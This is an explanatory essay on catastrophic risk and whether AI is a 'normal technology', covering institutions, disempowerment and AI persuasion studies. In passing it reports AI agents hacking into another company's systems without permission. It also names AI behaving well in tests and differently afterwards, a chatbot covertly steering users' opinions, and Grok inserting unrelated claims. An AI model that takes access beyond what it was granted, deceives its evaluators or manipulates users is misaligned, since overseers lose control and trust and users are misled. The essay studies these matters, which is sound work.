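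This dispute has affected a real safety assessment. Physicists had argued that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions and the Earth has survived. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was not enough evidence, since observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. By then, according to Ord and colleagues, an American accelerator had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it by using the age of the Earth. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

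Survivable disasters can be counted because they leave people to record them. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2 percent per year. Events that kill 10 percent are about a tenth as common, with a chance of 0.2 percent per year, or roughly 5 percent over the next 25 years. Older records are incomplete, so the true rates may have been higher.

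This pattern must break down somewhere before extinction, at least for natural disasters. If an event ten times as deadly were always a tenth as likely, an event that kills everyone would have a chance of 0.02 percent per year, or 2 percent per century. Modern humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, and their chance of surviving that long at 2 percent per century would be practically zero. Some people may distrust human survival as evidence, but other species last about a million years on average, which implies a risk of only 0.01 percent per century.

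The fossil record also shows that a long run of survival can end when something new arrives. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34 percent of mammals died out, compared with the 4 percent expected at the usual rate. Human hunters were probably the main cause in many places. Animals in Africa, which had evolved alongside humans, suffered least.

All 11 of Steinhardt's catastrophes were epidemics, famines or wars. Steinhardt concludes that a technology is not dangerous just because it is new, and that people should look for technologies that resemble past causes of mass death. These causes include organisms that copy themselves and whose victims have no defences against them. A mirror bacterium would fit that description closely, unlike a particle accelerator.

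### The end of civilisation, as forecast in 1932

People have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. After the First World War, many writers and politicians thought that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* collects examples. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Clement Attlee, then a leading member of the opposition, said much the same in a debate that year. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), poison gas kills the whole population of Europe.

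The Second World War brought the bombing of cities and killed about 7 percent of Europeans, a toll that Palladium compares with that of the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Within about a decade, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before they were bombed. The forecasters had correctly predicted what the new weapons would do to cities, but greatly underestimated how much damage a civilisation can recover from. They also did not foresee that Europe's armies would refrain from using gas against each other on the battlefield.

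Palladium adds later prophecies, such as the mass starvation that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s, and concludes that the demand for such apocalypses exceeds the supply. The list is a good reason to distrust a forecast that rests on a general sense of dread. Whether it is evidence against a particular danger depends on the forecast. Baldwin's could have come true and left survivors to confirm it, so its failure counts against his reasoning. Extinction would leave no survivors, so every earlier forecast of it that people can remember must have been false, however high the risk was.

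### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. As an example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from materials anyone can buy. Physicists in 1930 had no way to know that this was false, so Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky.

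Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself as a whole. He counts the death of 15 percent of the world's people as devastation, so humanity could survive some of the technologies he calls black balls.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, asks a similar question about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nielsen knows of none today but expects people to discover one eventually if science continues under present institutions. Such a discovery could surprise even experts. Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert and one of the most senior American officers, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen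 admits that this expectation about recipes for ruin rests partly on intuition, and suspects that training leads physicists and chemists to find it more natural than economists do.

Nielsen also argues that the urn is misleading because the colour of a ball is fixed, while the danger of a technology depends on what else people have. A germ that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous if someone had built a good shield first. People can therefore make some inventions safer by developing defences before the threat. If there is no defence against a technology, Nielsen thinks the only protection would be to stop the research that leads to it.

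Bostrom's remedy has drawn the strongest objections. Preventing any small group from using a cheap weapon of mass destruction might require constant surveillance of everyone, and Bostrom describes what that could look like. A government with that power could become a tyranny that nobody can remove, which is also an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis alone justifies such measures. Whether they would be worth it depends on how likely a black ball is, which cannot be determined from the technologies invented so far.

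## How far do these lessons apply to AI?

Most of the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Companies offer them to the public as chatbots and also turn them into agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Whether societies can absorb the harms of AI as they absorbed those of boilers and broadcasting depends on how fast it spreads, which institutions it weakens, and how large its first serious failures are.

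### Slow enough to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products, and they argue that the last step takes decades. Electricity did little for productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station because owners had to redesign whole factories around it. Safety can add further delay, as it did with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand road testing only as far as was safe.

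If AI spreads this slowly, institutions have time to respond in familiar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats and meatpacking as industries where companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They expect AI to follow the same pattern in many fields, though they concede that some uses will be more like social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. They favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example with early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone.

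*ai is not normal technology* objects that a technology's impacts can arrive gradually at first even if the technology is not normal. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they treat past patterns only as a default until specific evidence points the other way. A more serious problem is that slow adoption protects an institution only from the AI it chooses to use. A court that takes ten years to adopt AI can still receive AI-written filings tomorrow.

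Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In 2025 they wrote that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Bommasani wrote that adapting to AI would require "dramatic institutional change" (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, but they also expected AI to keep improving quickly. The 2025 and 2026 claims can both be true, because controlling a technology is different from adapting to it, but the newer claim implies that institutions must do much more.

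### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can act on. A baker who sees the price of wheat rise can buy less of it without knowing about a drought abroad, and a census records each household as a few ticked boxes. A language model summarises a vast body of writing and lets people draw on it. Every summary leaves something out. Engineers train a model to do well on average, so it tends to do worse in rare situations, and people from small groups are more likely to suffer from its mistakes.

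This comparison is only partly reassuring. Farrell and Shalizi point out that markets and bureaucracies made large-scale cooperation possible but often seem monstrous to the people they harm. They expect AI to solve some problems of organisation, worsen others and create new ones. They also think it is a mistake to see language models as future agents with goals of their own, a view shared by Alison Gopnik and James Evans, their co-authors on an earlier paper in 2025.

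Markets and bureaucracies, however, have mostly acted through people. A clerk can refuse an order or leak it, and a trader can stop trading. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts how AI agents created by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. Whether the agents had goals of their own matters little to the company they hacked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the danger depends on what a system can do, what it has access to, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, and that a system need not be conscious or hostile to be dangerous.

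### When good writing becomes cheap

AI might also damage institutions through ordinary use, without any accident or attack. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" because they erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another. Courts, universities and the press depend on people who reason together and answer for the result.

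That claim is too broad to test directly, but economists have measured one way that AI can weaken an institution. Employers, colleges and scientific conferences use writing to choose among people. The writing conveys information. Less obviously, the effort it takes helps distinguish people, because some find that effort more worthwhile than others.

Suppose a cover letter tailored to the job is worth $5 to an applicant. Writing one takes a good programmer $3 worth of time, because they quickly see what the job needs, but it takes a weak programmer $8 worth. Only good programmers write one, so employers can use the letters to find them. If AI writes the letters for free, everyone sends one, and employers can no longer use them to find the good programmers.

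Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found evidence of this on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small jobs. Before language models came into wide use, a cover letter noticeably more tailored to the job (by one standard deviation) improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Workers who wrote more tailored letters were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

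To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before AI, then simulated it without letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got jobs 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth got them 14 percent more often. Even when letters gave employers no information, the combined loss to workers and employers was only about 1 percent, mainly because employers paid lower wages and workers saved time on writing.

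Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it launched a tool on 19 April 2023 that wrote tailored letters for some paying members. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 percent, starting in the first month. It fell even for letters that workers had written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores. GPT-4, a more capable language model, was released a month before the tool, which makes it harder to say how much of this the tool caused.

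Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. This result is compatible with the simulation, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. The steady completion rate suggests that employers did not choose much worse workers, at least in the first five months. Newcomers probably lost the most, because they had no reputation on the site.

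Scientific conferences have a similar problem. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, said in its 2027 policies that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In November 2026 the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. At three reviews each, these papers would need about 5,000 reviews.

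The committee now limits each author to five submissions, makes them public under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Because an AI-written proof can be correct and important, the committee wants somebody to understand the good papers as well as to reject the bad ones. Explaining a proof on video takes more effort than submitting it, although an author could rehearse a script written by AI. Publishing names gives authors a reason to protect their reputations, but it may also favour well-known researchers, as reputation scores favour established freelancers. All 1,665 submissions arrived under the new rules, so the rules did not prevent the flood, though nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

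The employers adjusted within weeks, and the conference rewrote its rules between editions. Hartzog and Silbey themselves call this ability to adapt the "real superpower" of institutions. So far the evidence is stronger for their claim that AI erodes institutions than for their prediction that it will kill them. But employers could adjust quickly because Freelancer.com already had reputation scores they could use instead. A court judging a witness statement, or a teacher marking an essay, may have no such substitute.

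### What if institutions no longer need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people leverage, even if they seldom use it. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each company and ministry has a reason to replace people. People could then lose their leverage even if nobody intended it and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

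One argument is that governments respond to people only as long as they need their participation. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from wage taxes. A general strike that halved wages would cost it 40 percent of its revenue. If AI took over most of the work and wage taxes supplied only 20 percent, the same strike would cost it 10 percent. People could still vote, but the government would have much less to fear from ignoring the result.

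The best counterexample is Norway, which grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Its courts, parties and free elections were well established before the oil money arrived. Governments in many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they do not need. These examples show that laws and habits can protect people who have little economic leverage. But Norway still depends on its workers, and pensioners live in countries where most other adults work. No country has yet shown that such protections last when hardly anyone's work is needed.

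Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to still have work, because more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. That is plausible as long as people make the checking better. If AI becomes better at checking too, companies will have the same reason to replace the checkers.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a test for when delegating work to AI becomes permanent disempowerment. People can delegate decisions without losing control if they can still replace the system or change the arrangement. An office that can still work by hand when its AI fails can go back to its old methods, as Balinese farmers could because they had kept their temples. Going back would be much harder if the office had dismissed everyone who knew the job.

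### Does a chatbot persuade like a radio station?

Unlike a radio speaker, who addressed everyone at once, a chatbot can argue with each person separately, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results about how dangerous this is.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid people in Britain to discuss political issues by text with an AI or a human. AI moved people's opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8. After practising against the AI, the debaters reached almost 10, but the improvement could have been chance. Professional canvassers also did worse than AI. When the goal was to raise money for Save the Children, canvassers persuaded people to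 give an extra 7 pence from a £1 bonus, while AI persuaded them to give an extra 21.

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the debaters who had practised. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

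These results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They had assumed that skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion and that human slowness rarely matters. Both assumptions now look wrong for changing opinions in a text conversation. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a weak test of their prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, and they had warned beforehand against relying on small donations.

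Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1, which could easily be chance.

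The chatbot had few chances to pursue its hidden campaign. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users who did encounter the arguments barely changed their minds, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People given the persuasive chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it.

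Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of sitting through a persuasive conversation with an AI, while Velez and colleagues measured how rarely people have such conversations in ordinary use. Father Coughlin's radio audience tuned in to hear his opinions, but most people open a chatbot for help with something else. The effects of AI persuasion also seem to fade more than Coughlin's did. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Still, a shift of even 1 point could decide a close election, and people may start asking chatbots about politics more often.

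The comparison with radio works better for the question of who controls the message. Germany's regional stations once got all their political news from a single agency, and today a few companies run the most popular chatbots. In May 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Journalists quickly noticed, but a subtler change would be harder to spot. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers can also run experiments while the technology is still new, whereas they did not measure the effect of Nazi radio on votes until some eighty years after Hitler took power.

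### Adapting before the harm arrives

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues set out a framework for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of use. Many people at the time proposed controlling which systems companies built and who could use them. Such control becomes harder as more companies learn to build powerful AI, so Bernardi and colleagues also looked for ways to keep the use of AI from leading to harm.

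They divided these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, criminal penalties discourage people from sending fraudulent emails, filters block many of those that are sent, and refunds compensate people who lose money. Unlike absorbing a harm, adaptation can begin before the harm occurs. Society has to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

Much of the adaptation since then has happened one institution at a time, as with the employers and the STOC committee. American state legislators also introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, and dozens of AI bills have passed. Palfrey (2026) wrote in *Holding up more voices in this big week* that many more were pending in the states and Congress that September, but that governments still placed very few meaningful limits on AI. The same month, the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals and groups backed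 by foreign states were using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Such reports help people notice misuse, but a company that studies its own product has the same conflict of interest the lead industry had. In November Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### Will the failures be small enough and early enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from AI's mistakes much as they learned from burst boilers, each of which destroyed one boat and left survivors who could demand a better law. They think organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious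 company Waymo prospered while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to close.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goal a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Unlike the asteroid, however, AI could become more dangerous while researchers study the risk, because companies keep building more capable systems. A system might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can help detect it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI.

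The hack of July 2026 supports both sides. It was small enough to survive, and it became public, so companies and governments could learn from it. But the agents broke into systems that nobody had trusted them with. Giving AI more responsibility only as it earns trust is a good rule, but the rule does not protect people from a system that takes access without permission.

Learning from failures also takes time, and AI has been improving faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) had expected slower progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

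*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI advances during 2027 from doing all coding to being far more capable than people. It found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. At 65 percent, this advance would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

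Neither comparison refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which depends on slow adoption rather than slow invention. Kapoor and colleagues also think that progress on tasks with easily checked answers is weaker evidence of progress on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

AI can still change too quickly for the lessons from one failure to apply to later systems. Suppose companies release a new generation of AI every six months, and it takes three years to investigate an accident and pass a law. By the time the law takes effect, it applies to systems six generations newer than the one that failed. Congress took far longer to pass an effective boiler law, but the lessons from early explosions still applied because boilers in 1852 burst for much the same reasons as in 1817.

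A single AI failure could also do much more harm than a boiler explosion, because thousands of organisations may use the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor would reduce this danger by encouraging competition and making powerful models widely available. People who fear that AI will escape human control would rather have few developers, so that governments can monitor them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these two approaches inevitably conflict. Having many developers helps society find and fix problems if it can survive the failures, but if a single failure could be final, each additional developer adds to the total risk of ruin.

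Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating every large disaster as final. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could stop the process and why no group of people could survive it. A prediction of permanent disempowerment has to meet a similar standard, because people would have to lose every realistic way of regaining control. But disempowerment could happen without any disaster, if people handed over one decision after another to AI, each time with good results. A society that waits for a serious accident before acting might therefore lose control without ever having one.

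On 12 September 2026, leaders of three of the biggest AI companies seemed to agree that it was time to slow development. Palfrey welcomed this but doubted anything would change. Barrett thinks that talk of catastrophe from company leaders distracts people from those leaders' responsibility for what they build. Kapoor and colleagues oppose preserving existing institutions for its own sake, but accept that slower change "can buy valuable time". How much time society needs depends partly on how long it takes to trace and correct the cause of a failure like the one in July, and on whether companies release more capable agents before that work is done.
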